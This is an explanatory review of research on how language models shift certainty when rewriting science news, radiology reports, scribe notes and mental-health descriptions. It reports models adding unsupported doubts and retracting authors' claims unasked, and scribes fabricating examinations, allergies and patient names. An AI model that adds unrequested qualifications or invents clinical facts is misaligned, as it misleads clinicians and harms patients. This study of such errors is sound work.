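| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
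| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Larger Claude models distorted less on the news task, where total distortion fell from 74.8 per cent for Haiku to 55.7 per cent for Opus. Larger size helped Gemini a little and did not help GPT. On radiology, Opus 4.7 distorted almost as many sentences as Haiku. None of the eight models had a distortion rate below 39.5 per cent on news or 11.1 per cent on radiology.

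The overall ratios hide differences in direction between tasks. The full gpt-5.4 weakened twice as many news sentences as it strengthened, but on radiology it strengthened nearly six for every one it weakened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did roughly the reverse. Belem and colleagues describe a general bias towards inflation, which fits most of these models on most tasks, but a hospital could not use a model's results on science news to predict how it would change X-ray reports.

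### Whole documents and repeated rewriting

People seldom paste in one sentence at a time, so in a further test the five original models paraphrased and summarised 500 academic abstracts, and paraphrased and simplified the findings sections of 800 chest X-ray reports. The judge first matched each claim in the rewrite to its counterpart in the source, because a model working on a whole document can merge or drop claims.

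Distortion was much rarer here, affecting 15 to 24.8 per cent of the claims in abstracts and 2 to 5 per cent of the sentences in X-ray reports. But the imbalance in the abstracts was greater, with 3.1 to 11.3 claims strengthened for every one weakened. Belem and colleagues call these results initial evidence because they have not checked the matching procedure against human readers as thoroughly as they checked the sentence test.

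Part of the drop in radiology occurs because most sentences in a findings section are plain descriptions, such as "The right lung is clear", which leave little to overstate. But findings sections in this collection average about six sentences, so even a 5 per cent rate per sentence would mean roughly one altered sentence for every three reports. If the altered sentence is the one about a possible pneumonia, copying the other five accurately does little to make up for it.

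A record may also be rewritten more than once, for instance when a scribe's note becomes a referral letter and then a summary of the referral. To imitate this, each model paraphrased a sentence, then its own paraphrase, and so on for five rounds. Nearly all the change in scientific findings came in the first round, but in radiology the share of sentences made more certain kept growing in later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the sentences after one round and 40 per cent after five. The share made less certain stayed nearly flat for all the models.

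A statement can lose its uncertainty through small changes that each look harmless. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (small collections of fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and finally "are present". A reviewer who saw only the first two versions would probably approve the change, though one who saw the last two might catch it. The sources gave many opportunities for this, since the radiology sentences had about three times as many uncertainty markers per 100 words as the scientific ones.

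### Broader claims with the hedges left in

A summary can keep every hedge in its source and still claim too much by applying the conclusion more widely than the source does. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals.

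They classed a conclusion as generalised if it met at least one of three criteria. The first was being a generic, which is a statement about a whole category without a limit such as "many" or "75 per cent", for example "parental warmth is protective". The second was describing a result in the present tense, which suggests that it applies to everyone, rather than in the past tense, which limits it to the people in the study. The third was recommending an action. They then checked whether the summaries contained such conclusions more often than the originals did.

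One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT's summary, the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The word "suggest" makes the sentence more tentative, but the claim now covers coffee in general instead of the people in one trial. Belem and colleagues' measure might well score this as deflation. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broadened claims contained hedges of this kind, so their results can't be added to the CD figures or used to confirm them.

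Across all models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in summaries as in the original abstracts. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, while the odds for LLaMA 3.3 (70B) were 39 times as high. Odds ratios make such gaps look bigger than they are when the outcome is common, so raw counts are easier to interpret. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 89 of LLaMA's 100 summaries. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, the share of texts with generalised conclusions was 26 to 73 percentage points higher in summaries than in abstracts, depending on the prompt.

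Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made the problem worse, roughly doubling the odds compared with a simple request for a summary, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with that instruction. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's choice of words as predictable as possible, cut the odds by 76 per cent compared with a common higher setting. But Belem and colleagues found that the most predictable setting increased distortion of certainty by 9 to 20 per cent. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a remedy for one problem may not fix the other.

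Most of the models in the summary study are now old, but a follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests that the preference for generics continued into at least the next generation. ChatGPT-5 favoured generics for reporting science, whereas the human respondents clearly did not.

### How people compare

People were exaggerating research long before language models could. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories to find out where the exaggeration came in. Much of it was already in the press releases, which scientists approve, as the same group pointed out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016). A journalist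 who accurately rewrote an exaggerated press release would still have misled readers about the research.

Press releases overstated cause and effect less often after academic research on health news drew attention to the problem, according to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020).

Belem and colleagues say that studies of this kind usually find around 30 per cent of findings inflated. That figure measures something different from CD, so they also ran their own judge on the human-written news sentences that came with their scientific findings. The CD was 23.9 per cent for those sentences, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 per cent for the five models' news rewrites.

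They warn that this is not a controlled comparison. The journalists wrote for real publications, with editors and possibly an interview with the scientist to draw on, rather than rewriting a single sentence on request. Some of their changes in certainty may reflect what they learned elsewhere. But extra information would give the journalists more reason than the models had to depart from the source, which makes the models' higher rate harder to excuse. At the least, the models were not simply reproducing the average amount of distortion in human science news.

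Peters and Chin-Yee make a closer comparison, at least for scope. Experts had already summarised the medical articles in their study for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for clinicians. Those summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalised conclusion. The odds of one were almost five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'. Journal Watch sets a high standard because its writers are specialists writing for other specialists. A university press office might have done no better than the models.

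### When the author's position changes

Rewriting can also change an author's position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. About half of those 55 used it to generate much of their text. The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9 per cent higher among these heavy users than among people writing alone.

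If anything, that resembles certainty deflation. The evidence is weaker than the random assignment suggests, because only access to the chatbot was random and participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong view about money may have been more willing to let a chatbot write for them. The study did not ask participants for their views beforehand, so we can't tell how many essays misrepresented those views.

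The second part of the study avoids that problem by starting from finished drafts. Three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written in 2021, and their revisions tended to be more supportive of the cars. One student had ended with "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", because the perks did not outweigh the cons. A Claude Haiku model, asked to revise the essay for grammar, dropped the "perhaps". It also reversed the reason, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

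The models in this part of the study usually also received an expert's feedback on the essay, which could include criticism of its arguments, so some of the damage may have come from models trying to follow that feedback. In grammar revisions without it, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the essays' meaning only about a third as much, by the researchers' numerical measure. The researchers also didn't count how often a "perhaps" disappeared, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

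### Newer models and the opposite error

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several models released since Belem and colleagues ran their tests in the spring of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6-astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that each paragraph would hold up under peer review, and they found a lot of deflation.

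GPT-6-astra softened 38 per cent of the authors' claims. It retracted another 7.9 per cent, writing that the claim did not hold as stated or that the authors had not shown it. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12 per cent and retracted 0.4 per cent. Successive GPT models have softened more claims, from 15 per cent for GPT-4o to 28 per cent for GPT-5.5. This is at least consistent with GPT-5.4's tendency to weaken science news.

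GPT-6-astra also added doubts that had no basis in the paragraph. In passages analysing results, it added 1.3 such doubts per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the original passages. Two PhD students checked some of these against the full papers and found most of them redundant. Most of the retractions, however, corrected claims that really were overstated. But the model had seen only one paragraph, so even its correct retractions went beyond the evidence it had.

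The number of unsupported qualifications depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the 12 models added any, and GPT-6-astra added almost none even after polishing the same paragraph three times. Asking for a scientifically accurate paragraph, without mentioning reviewers, brought back about 80 per cent of GPT-6-astra's extra qualifications.

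People who ask for a more professional version of their notes want something much closer to polishing than to preparation for peer review, so the result sounds reassuring. However, counting the qualifications a model added doesn't show whether it removed any, so a model that deleted every "may" in a paragraph and added nothing would score zero.

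## What do AI medical scribes do with reports, plans and examinations?

A scribe's task is harder than the one in those tests, because it starts from a conversation instead of a finished sentence. Patients repeat what another doctor told them, clinicians think aloud and change their minds, and the scribe has to sort it all under headings such as history, examination and plan. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The scribe's note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

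Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, describe this case as part of a census of scribe errors. They put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and checked the resulting 565 notes. They reported 618 verified findings across 177 notes (31.3 per cent).

### How the census worked

The researchers work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in persuading buyers to test scribes. They didn't use the company's products for the measurements, and they published their prompts and the transcript evidence for every finding. They withheld the names of the three scribes and the full text of the notes.

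The researchers used 57 recorded British consultations between clinicians and actors, 45 simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios they wrote, so no real patients took part. Thirty of the 40 scenarios deliberately include details that scribes tend to mishandle.

Claude Opus 5, a language model, went through every note twelve times, looking for one kind of error in each of the first eleven passes and for anything else in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute those 5,898 against the transcript, with a third model to settle disagreements, and 618 survived. A physician who co-wrote the study judged a sample of 21 survivors without knowing which candidates the models had accepted, and upheld 20. A clinician from outside the study upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

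The 31.3 per cent is not an estimate for scribes in everyday use. The scribes had no patient records, so when a name was inaudible in a recording, they sometimes made one up. One patient was named "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy. Without invented identities and calendar dates, the figure falls to 24.8 per cent. It also depends on the mix of consultations, since 43.4 per cent of notes from the British recordings had a finding, against 13.5 per cent of notes from the ten scenarios without planted details. Because no clinicians wrote notes on the same consultations, the census can't show whether scribes do worse than the people they are replacing.

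The 618 findings also include duplicates, because several passes could report the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. One scribe also wrote two notes for every consultation, which gave it two chances to make the same mistake. The counts are therefore better evidence of what kinds of error scribes make than of how often they make them.

### Examinations, plans and readings

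The researchers grouped similar findings into 17 classes. In five of these classes, the scribes often kept the topic of a statement but changed what it was based on or whether something had happened.

| Change | In the consultation | In the note | Findings | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History written up as an examination | a telephone call with no examination | examination findings, as if observed | 42 | 10 |
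| Planned investigation recorded as done | an ECG (a heart tracing) still to be arranged with reception | ECG performed in clinic that day | 32 | 11 |
| Options recorded as prescriptions | a choice between two antibiotics | both antibiotics issued | 14 | 4 |
| Home or unmeasured values entered as vital signs | a temperature of 37°C that the patient took at home | an observed temperature of 13.7°C | 13 | 4 |
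| Laboratory values altered or given a new source | a patient's recollection of an HbA1c of about 7.7 per cent | HbA1c of 7.0 per cent | 21 | 4 |

A scribe that writes up a telephone history as an examination makes the same mistake as one that files Tom's pacing under Objective. A patient may describe a rash accurately over the phone, but a clinician who sees it can press on it and compare it with other rashes, so later readers give an examination more weight. Two of the three scribes made this error. The researchers had no reliable list of which consultations were remote, so we don't know how many telephone calls the scribes wrote up correctly.

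The home temperature has a similar problem, although the wrong number might make it easier to catch. No clinician would believe a reading of 13.7°C, so someone would probably check it. If the scribe had put the correct 37°C in the same place, the note would have been wrong only about who took the temperature and with what thermometer, and a reviewer would have had little reason to check.

Recording the ECG as done is modality hardening, because in the conversation the test depended on reception finding a free slot. A colleague who reads the note may waste time looking for the result, or may assume it was normal because nobody mentioned a problem. All three scribes recorded planned investigations as done. The antibiotics are another case of hardening, because the clinician offered a choice and the note recorded two decisions.

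HbA1c measures average blood sugar over the previous few months. Many guidelines set a target of around 7 per cent, so changing 7.7 to 7.0 could make a patient's diabetes look better controlled than it is. The note also turned an approximate figure from memory into a definite one. However, this class includes both numbers that are wrong and numbers whose source changed, and the published totals don't separate them.

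The four classes other than laboratory values contain 101 of the 618 findings, or about 16 per cent. A model graded 100 of these 101 for severity and rated 97 as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. Across the whole census, the proportion was 77 per cent. Both figures are high partly because the earlier stages had already removed most of the trivial errors.

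Some similar changes are in other classes. In one consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the current clinician had given the advice. In another, the clinician suggested a thumb spica, a splint for the thumb and wrist, and immediately took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note read "Thumb spica applied". All 11 findings about the splint come from that one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors.

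The speakers in these conversations did mention aspirin and a thumb spica, but the notes misrepresent what they said: one was asking a question, and the other was withdrawing a suggestion.

A scribe can also present missing information as fact. During a consultation about chest pain, the recording didn't pick up the patient's answer to a question about allergies. One scribe noted a definite aspirin allergy. Doctors often give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack, so this entry could lead them to withhold a useful treatment. If the scribe had written "Allergy status not audible", they would have known to ask again.

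### What the reviewers threw out

The 16 per cent figure could easily be too low, because the two reviewing models were told to refute a candidate if they could defend doing so or were in doubt. The acceptable grounds included normal documentation conventions and "justified clinical inference". Either could justify accepting a scribe's change from "this could be an ulcer" to "peptic ulcer disease".

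One of the twelve passes looked specifically for plans or possibilities written as done or definite. It produced 552 candidates that went to review, and only 25 survived. That is 4.5 per cent, the lowest rate of any category. For wrong doses and measurements, which a reviewer can check by comparing two numbers, the rate was 32.2 per cent. (The table has more than 25 findings about plans and options because other passes came across them too.)

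Many of the refusals were probably right, since the first stage deliberately proposed more errors than it expected to keep. But the two clinicians also reviewed 13 refused candidates that the reviewing models had rated as important, and judged all 13 to be real errors. In one, the note turned a clinician's speculation and an ambiguous "yes" from the patient into a confirmed list of current medication. In another, the clinician had explained that a rash that doesn't fade under pressure is a warning sign of meningitis. The patient's rash did fade, but the note read as though it didn't.

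Thirteen cases are too few to estimate how many real errors the reviewers discarded. The clinicians also accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in these samples, so they may have tended to agree with anything presented as an error. Still, the same model accepted far more candidates when its instructions were more lenient, so the final count depends heavily on the instructions, as it did for Vachhani and colleagues.

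None of the 17 classes covers tentative diagnoses that became firm, although Belem and colleagues often found something similar in paraphrases. Scribes may seldom make this change because they assemble a note from a conversation rather than reword a single sentence. Or they may make it regularly, and the reviewers accepted it as clinical inference. The census doesn't show which explanation is right, so the missing class is not good evidence that scribes seldom make this change.

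### Dropped diagnoses and softened warnings

Scribes also make the opposite error, leaving out a diagnosis the clinician gave. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient "I think your symptoms are suggestive of something called gastroenteritis". The note included the advice that followed but no diagnosis, so the next reader would know what the clinician recommended but not why.

There were 53 findings of this kind, or about 32 distinct errors, across 22 consultations. They all came from one scribe and appeared in both of its note formats, so the cause may be how that product builds its notes. The clinician had said the diagnosis out loud, so caution about inference doesn't explain the errors. A scribe could have recorded "symptoms suggestive of gastroenteritis" without adding anything, even under Australia's strict rule on new clinical content.

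In ten findings, from four consultations, urgent warnings became routine in the notes. One clinician told a patient to get in touch urgently if they suddenly gained weight. In the note, the instruction for weight gain was to book an ordinary appointment. The patient had heard the original warning, but a receptionist or nurse who checked the note when the patient rang would have seen no reason to hurry.

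In another 16 findings, the notes recorded that patients had denied swelling or redness. One of these patients had complained of inflamed knees, and the clinician had found both swelling and redness on examination. The note records the opposite of what the patient said, but just as firmly, so this is neither inflation nor deflation.

It would be misleading to calculate a ratio like the one for paraphrases from the 53 dropped diagnoses and the 101 findings in the first four classes, because a diagnosis missing from a note has no expressed certainty to compare with the original. The warnings are closer to deflation, but they concern urgency, and a note can state with complete certainty that something isn't urgent.

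### Why another study reports 1.47 per cent

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report a far lower figure in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes and found hallucinations in 191 of the sentences, or 1.47 per cent. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which was developing its own note-writing product.

Much of the difference from 31.3 per cent comes from counting sentences instead of notes. Notes in this study averaged about 29 sentences, so the 191 hallucinated sentences come to roughly 42 per 100 notes. The 265 distinct errors in the census come to 47 per 100 notes, though that includes omissions. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their headline figures, though this may be a coincidence because they used different models and standards.

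The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers ran 18 rounds with different prompts and procedures, mostly reusing 25 of the British mock consultations that also appear in the census. Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The hallucination rate averaged 1.47 per cent but varied a lot between rounds. One round, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

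In another round, clinicians wrote the notes themselves. Their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. The census has no such comparison with humans, but this one is small and comes from a company with an interest in the result.

The doctors classed 84 of the hallucinations (44 per cent) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Omissions were more common, at 3.45 per cent of the sentences in the transcripts, but only 16.7 per cent of the omissions were major.

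Asgari and colleagues divided the hallucinations into four types: 82 fabrications, 56 negations, 33 cases in which the model mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 errors of causality.

An error of causality occurs when the model speculates about the cause of a condition without explicit support. An example would be writing "headaches due to work stress" when the patient mentioned headaches and, later, a stressful new job. This error belongs with the changes discussed here because it presents an inference as part of the record. In a negation error, the note denies a clinically relevant fact, as with the inflamed knees. Negation errors appeared mostly in the Plan section and contradicted the conversation. They can do a lot of harm, but they reverse a claim rather than make it firmer.

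None of the four types is designed for notes that change "may" to "is" or record a planned test as completed. If a note listed a planned ECG as done, one doctor might have called it a fabrication, while another might have accepted it because the conversation mentioned an ECG. The published totals don't show whether such errors were counted, so the 1.47 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how often scribes overstate certainty.

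This study's hallucination rate is also at the very bottom of the published range for medical summaries. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of this kind, gives that range as 1.47 to 61.6 per cent.

### When the source is already a written note

Some scribe errors have an obvious cause, such as poor audio or a speaker who changes direction mid-sentence. But models have made similar errors when summarising clinicians' written notes.

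In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams, Bains and colleagues had the same 2023 version of GPT-4 summarise the notes from 100 emergency visits and told it not to add any information. One summary gave the final plan as following up on laboratory results and psychiatric recommendations. That was the interim plan when one doctor handed over to another, and the final decision was that the patient was safe for discharge. Another summary misreported a painkiller that a doctor had ordered but the patient never received.

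The opposite error also occurred. One patient already had appointments for a colonoscopy and with a blood specialist, but the summary said that staff had advised the patient to make them. A patient who followed that summary might try to book a second colonoscopy.

Only 10 of the 100 summaries had an inaccuracy, which the study defined as a mistake whose correct version was in the original note. Many more, 42 per cent, had unsupported additions. Some of these additions arose because software had removed identifying details from the notes, and in 15 instances GPT-4 filled in a gap that the software had left. In one of these gaps, GPT-4 wrote a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. The word "likely" made the guess sound like a doctor's cautious opinion.

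In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) used a task closer to the support worker's request. They had three small open models rephrase 4.6 million hospital notes in high-quality English, "as in clinical notes written by medical professionals". The notes were already professional, so little except the wording needed to change.

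The researchers checked the facts in only 25 of those notes, for two of the three models. They used Gemini 2.5 to split each rephrased note into separate claims and test whether the original note supported them. The original supported 97.2 per cent of the claims from Mistral's model and 90.3 per cent of those from Llama. Because each note contains many claims, that works out to roughly three unsupported claims per note for Mistral and nearly seven for Llama.

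One of the researchers then sorted a sample of the errors by type and found that misreading the clinical context was the most common. The researchers published examples but no count for each type, so we can't infer from the size of the collection how often certainty changed.

Several of the examples do involve how certain a claim is or where it came from. One rephrased note stated that an MRI scan had "confirmed" an infarction (tissue death from lack of blood), when the original supported this only as a likely explanation. Another credited an occupational therapist with clearing a patient for discharge to rehabilitation, when a physiotherapist had made that decision. A third stated that iron supplements had treated a patient's anaemia, but the original recorded only a test related to iron.

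In another case, the note on a patient with low blood sugar read "He states that he is asymptomatic". The rephrased version dropped "he states" and described him as asymptomatic, although the rest of the original note showed that he had symptoms. The attribution mattered because the patient's account differed from what the staff had observed, which might itself have been a sign that his low blood sugar was affecting him.

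*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports in its discussion that one AI summary replaced "moderate" with "severe" when describing a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The summary was one of 147 that ten doctors in San Diego commented on. The tool that produced them was built into the doctors' record system and used the original GPT-4 from March 2023.

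However, in a comment printed in the same paper, a doctor reports the reverse, that the cardiology assessment recorded severe stenosis and the summary called it moderate. If both passages concern the same patient, one of them must be wrong, and the comment is the more direct evidence because it came from the doctor who compared the assessment with the summary. Doctors often consider replacing the valve when stenosis is severe but usually monitor moderate stenosis, so an understatement could delay treatment. The case shows that a summary can change how serious a disease appears, but it isn't good evidence that models exaggerate.

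## When does a description of behaviour become a diagnosis or a risk label?

Doctors who doubt a summary that calls the narrowing of a heart valve severe can repeat the scan, but descriptions of behaviour can seldom be checked this way. If a care worker writes that a woman stayed in bed until noon and didn't answer her phone, there could be several explanations, as with Tom's pacing, and a later reader can't use a blood test to find out which one is right.

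A rewrite can move away from that sentence in steps, and each step adds a claim. "Low mood" adds a feeling the worker never mentioned. "Depressive symptoms" attributes the feeling to an illness. "Depression" implies that the feeling has lasted for some time and interferes with her life, since a diagnosis usually requires both, and a single morning can't show either. "At risk of self-neglect" is a prediction, which is even harder to disprove, because if she turns out to be fine, staff may conclude that their extra visits worked.

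A label can also lead people to read later events as evidence for it. Someone who has seen "depression" in the file may take the next unanswered call as another sign of it.

Experts often disagree about such labels. In *Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025), six experienced psychiatrists and psychotherapists read interviews with seven people and diagnosed them. Their agreement was barely better than chance, at 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had only text and couldn't watch the patients or ask them questions, as they could in a clinic, so they were in much the same position as a model that rewrites someone's notes.

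### Ordinary worries read as symptoms

*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at BetterHelp, an online therapy company. They wrote or borrowed seven descriptions that fit conditions such as depression, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder without naming them. An eighth description, of a fictional character called John with "daily troubles", serves as the healthy comparison. John sometimes worries, feels a little sad or sleeps badly. He argues with his family now and then, but he enjoys company and nothing much is going wrong in his life.

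Eight models answered 14 multiple-choice questions about each person and wrote out their reasoning. Some questions were about social contact, such as whether the model would be willing to have the person as a neighbour. Others were about the likelihood of violence, mental illness or a chemical imbalance in the brain. The models had the role of an expert therapist in the main version of the prompt, but had instructions to answer as a generic respondent and not to play a therapist in the comparison version.

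Two clinical psychologists drew up categories of stigmatising reasoning. One category, "pathologization of normal or cultural behavior", covers reasoning that frames such behaviour as a symptom of mental illness. Claude Opus 4.5 then tagged the reasoning by category and rated each tagged passage from 1 (no stigma) to 5 (overt stigma). The researchers counted ratings of 2 or more. Two clinicians checked 100 examples, accepted 95.1 per cent of the model's tags and found that it had caught 91.6 per cent of what it should have tagged.

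Most models in the main comparison produced between 40 and 58 passages tagged as stigmatising in response to John's description, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced 18. Each model answered 42 questions about him (14 for each of three levels of education), so most averaged about one such passage per answer. These totals cover every category, the most common of which was treating ordinary difficulties as symptoms. Earlier research had looked only at the models' final answers and found no stigma towards people like John.

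Models did this less when the prompt didn't cast them as therapists, but they still did it. Sankar and colleagues give no figure for the drop, so we can't tell how much of the problem the role accounts for. They saw the clearest difference with religion. Models in the therapist role occasionally interpreted religious practices as possible psychiatric symptoms, but they didn't do this without the role. Asking for a note "as a clinician would write it" may have a similar effect, although role prompts are only one possible cause of inflated rewrites.

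These results warrant caution for two reasons. The model that judged the reasoning was also one of the models under test, and it did best on John's case. The clinicians' check makes it unlikely that the model strongly favoured its own answers, but doesn't rule out a milder bias. Several of the questions also introduced the idea of illness. A model asked how likely John is to have a mental illness can hardly answer without considering whether his bad nights are a symptom.

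The coding is also open to dispute. One description is of a man who weighs himself most mornings, avoids food unless he knows its exact calories, and privately fears losing control over a single cheat meal. The researchers wrote it to represent an eating disorder, but when a model wrote that he "shows signs of an eating disorder", they classed this as pathologising because it ignored the online wellness culture he was following. John's description is a better test because nothing in it supports a diagnosis.

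The schizophrenia description resembles the note about Tom in describing a man who paces at night and is convinced that people are spying on him, but it adds voices that give him orders, skipped meals and six months of withdrawal from ordinary life. A model that has learned to associate all these details could easily add the others when it sees only the first two.

### How distressed is the writer?

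Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, compared models with members of the writer's own group, who had some reason to understand the writer. In the study, 321 people rated the distress in 1,198 posts from Reddit forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. Each post got ratings from at least four members of the relevant group, who knew which forum it came from, and at least four outsiders, who did not.

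The possible ratings were none, mild, and moderate or worse. A post could be rated moderate or worse if the writer expressed hopelessness or thoughts of self-harm, or if the distress interfered with daily life, such as sleep or work. The table shows how often, in per cent, outsiders and models rated a post above or below the group's combined rating.

| Rater | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| Human outsiders | 18 | 19 |
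| Olmo-3 (7B) | 42 | 4 |
| Ministral-3 (8B) | 33 | 7 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 23 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6 | 33.7 |

The outsiders' errors were balanced between overrating and underrating distress, so a lack of inside knowledge doesn't explain why the three open models (Olmo, Ministral and Qwen) tended to overrate it. GPT-5's errors also look balanced overall, but like Gemini it tended to overrate posts that the groups considered mildly distressed or not distressed at all. Claude Opus 4 instead tended to underrate distress, and rated a third of all posts too low.

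The researchers deliberately chose many emotional posts, which raised the rates of overestimation. In a random sample of 240 posts, the open models and Gemini still overrated more often than they underrated.

Aquilina and colleagues looked for the cause of the overestimates in the reasoning that two open models wrote for 37 posts. In one recurring pattern, which they called "impairment over-inference", the models treated a difficult situation as proof that the writer was failing to cope with it. The models counted frustration over a job search as occupational impairment, and exhaustion from childcare as interference with daily life. One person wrote of an "existential crisis" because partners said they didn't feel needed. The men who rated this post considered the distress mild, but Qwen3 rated it moderate or worse, partly because it treated the remark about partners as evidence of damaged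 relationships.

When the researchers told Qwen3 which forum the post came from and showed it other posts with the group's ratings, it lowered its rating to mild. The same kind of context led it to underrate the distress of a veteran who felt guilty about an expected disability award and mentioned "icky thoughts" about self-harm. Other veterans rated that distress as mild. Qwen3 first rated it as moderate or worse, but with the examples it changed its rating to no distress, with high confidence, because one example was a routine question about benefits.

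The researchers picked the 37 posts to cover different kinds of error, so the posts can't show how common each kind is. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

A group's verdict is not a diagnosis either. One veteran wrote about having vivid reactions to the 4 July fireworks and feeling about to lose touch with reality. Other veterans called this mild, while outsiders called it moderate or worse. Aquilina and colleagues explain that veterans know how common such reactions are among them. That may make veterans better judges of how alarmed the writer was, but a common reaction can still need treatment.

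### Some diagnoses come more easily than others

Drożdż and colleagues also gave 16 models the interviews that their six clinicians had disagreed about. The interviews were life stories told in Polish, some more than 30 pages long. Three speakers had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships. Three had narcissistic personality disorder, which involves self-importance and a need for admiration. The seventh was healthy. Four other experts had confirmed each patient's diagnosis in hospital. Each model diagnosed each person three times.

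| Measure (per cent) | Models | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline patients diagnosed as borderline | 97.9 | 66.7 |
| Borderline diagnoses that were correct | 72.7 | 100 |
| Narcissistic patients diagnosed as narcissistic | 3.5 | 33.3 |
| Diagnoses marked as "guessing" | 0 | 19 |

The models almost never missed borderline personality disorder, but they were wrong more than a quarter of the times they named it. They recognised narcissistic personality disorder in only five of 144 attempts, all by two Gemini models. They also diagnosed avoidant personality disorder 54 times in 336, though none of the seven people had it.

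Models still rated the severity of the narcissistic patients' problems correctly more often than the clinicians did, in 41 per cent of attempts compared with 22 per cent. Drożdż and colleagues suggest that models avoid the word "narcissism" because developers train them to be agreeable, and the word sounds like an insult to the person telling the story. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the severity ratings better than the idea that the models missed the behaviour.

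Some models diagnosed less readily. GPT-4o called the patients healthy in 10 of its 18 attempts, and GPT-4.1 did so in five. Calling a patient healthy could be as harmful as a false diagnosis if it delayed treatment.

The models' confidence is more worrying than their accuracy. Twelve of the 16 models got the diagnosis right in 57.1 per cent of attempts, compared with an average of 51.4 per cent for the clinicians. Several clinicians cut their explanations short because they thought the text contained too little information. No model withheld a diagnosis for that reason, and none used the lowest confidence rating.

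The explanations also differed in wording. Words such as "persistent", "chronic" and "rigid" were typical of the models, while "lack" and "data" were typical of the clinicians, some of whom were pointing out how little information they had. A life story covers decades, so "persistent" may have been fair here, but a model that added it when polishing the notes from one shift would be describing a history that the notes don't contain.

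All these percentages are based on seven people. Asking 16 models about the same patient three times shows how consistently they interpret that patient's case, but it gives little evidence of how they would interpret a different patient's.

### From reading people to rewriting notes about them

Sankar and colleagues tested answers to survey questions, Aquilina and colleagues tested ratings, and Drożdż and colleagues tested diagnosis, so none of the three experiments asked a model to rewrite anything. The results show which conclusions models favour when asked to interpret a person, and how readily they reach firm conclusions on thin evidence, but not how often those conclusions end up in a rewritten note. A model that overrates distress may still copy "I'm a bit worried" word for word, because improving the prose doesn't require it to decide how worried the writer is. A model with no leaning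 towards any diagnosis can still make one sound certain by deleting the word "possible".

The experiments are most relevant when the request leaves room for interpretation. A support worker who asks for tidier grammar gives the model little reason to classify anyone, but asking for a clinical summary, or pasting notes into a form with a box for "presenting problems", is more likely to prompt it to do what the models did in these tests. The errors would then probably vary with the model, and some models would understate the problem.

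### Suicidal thoughts that nobody expressed

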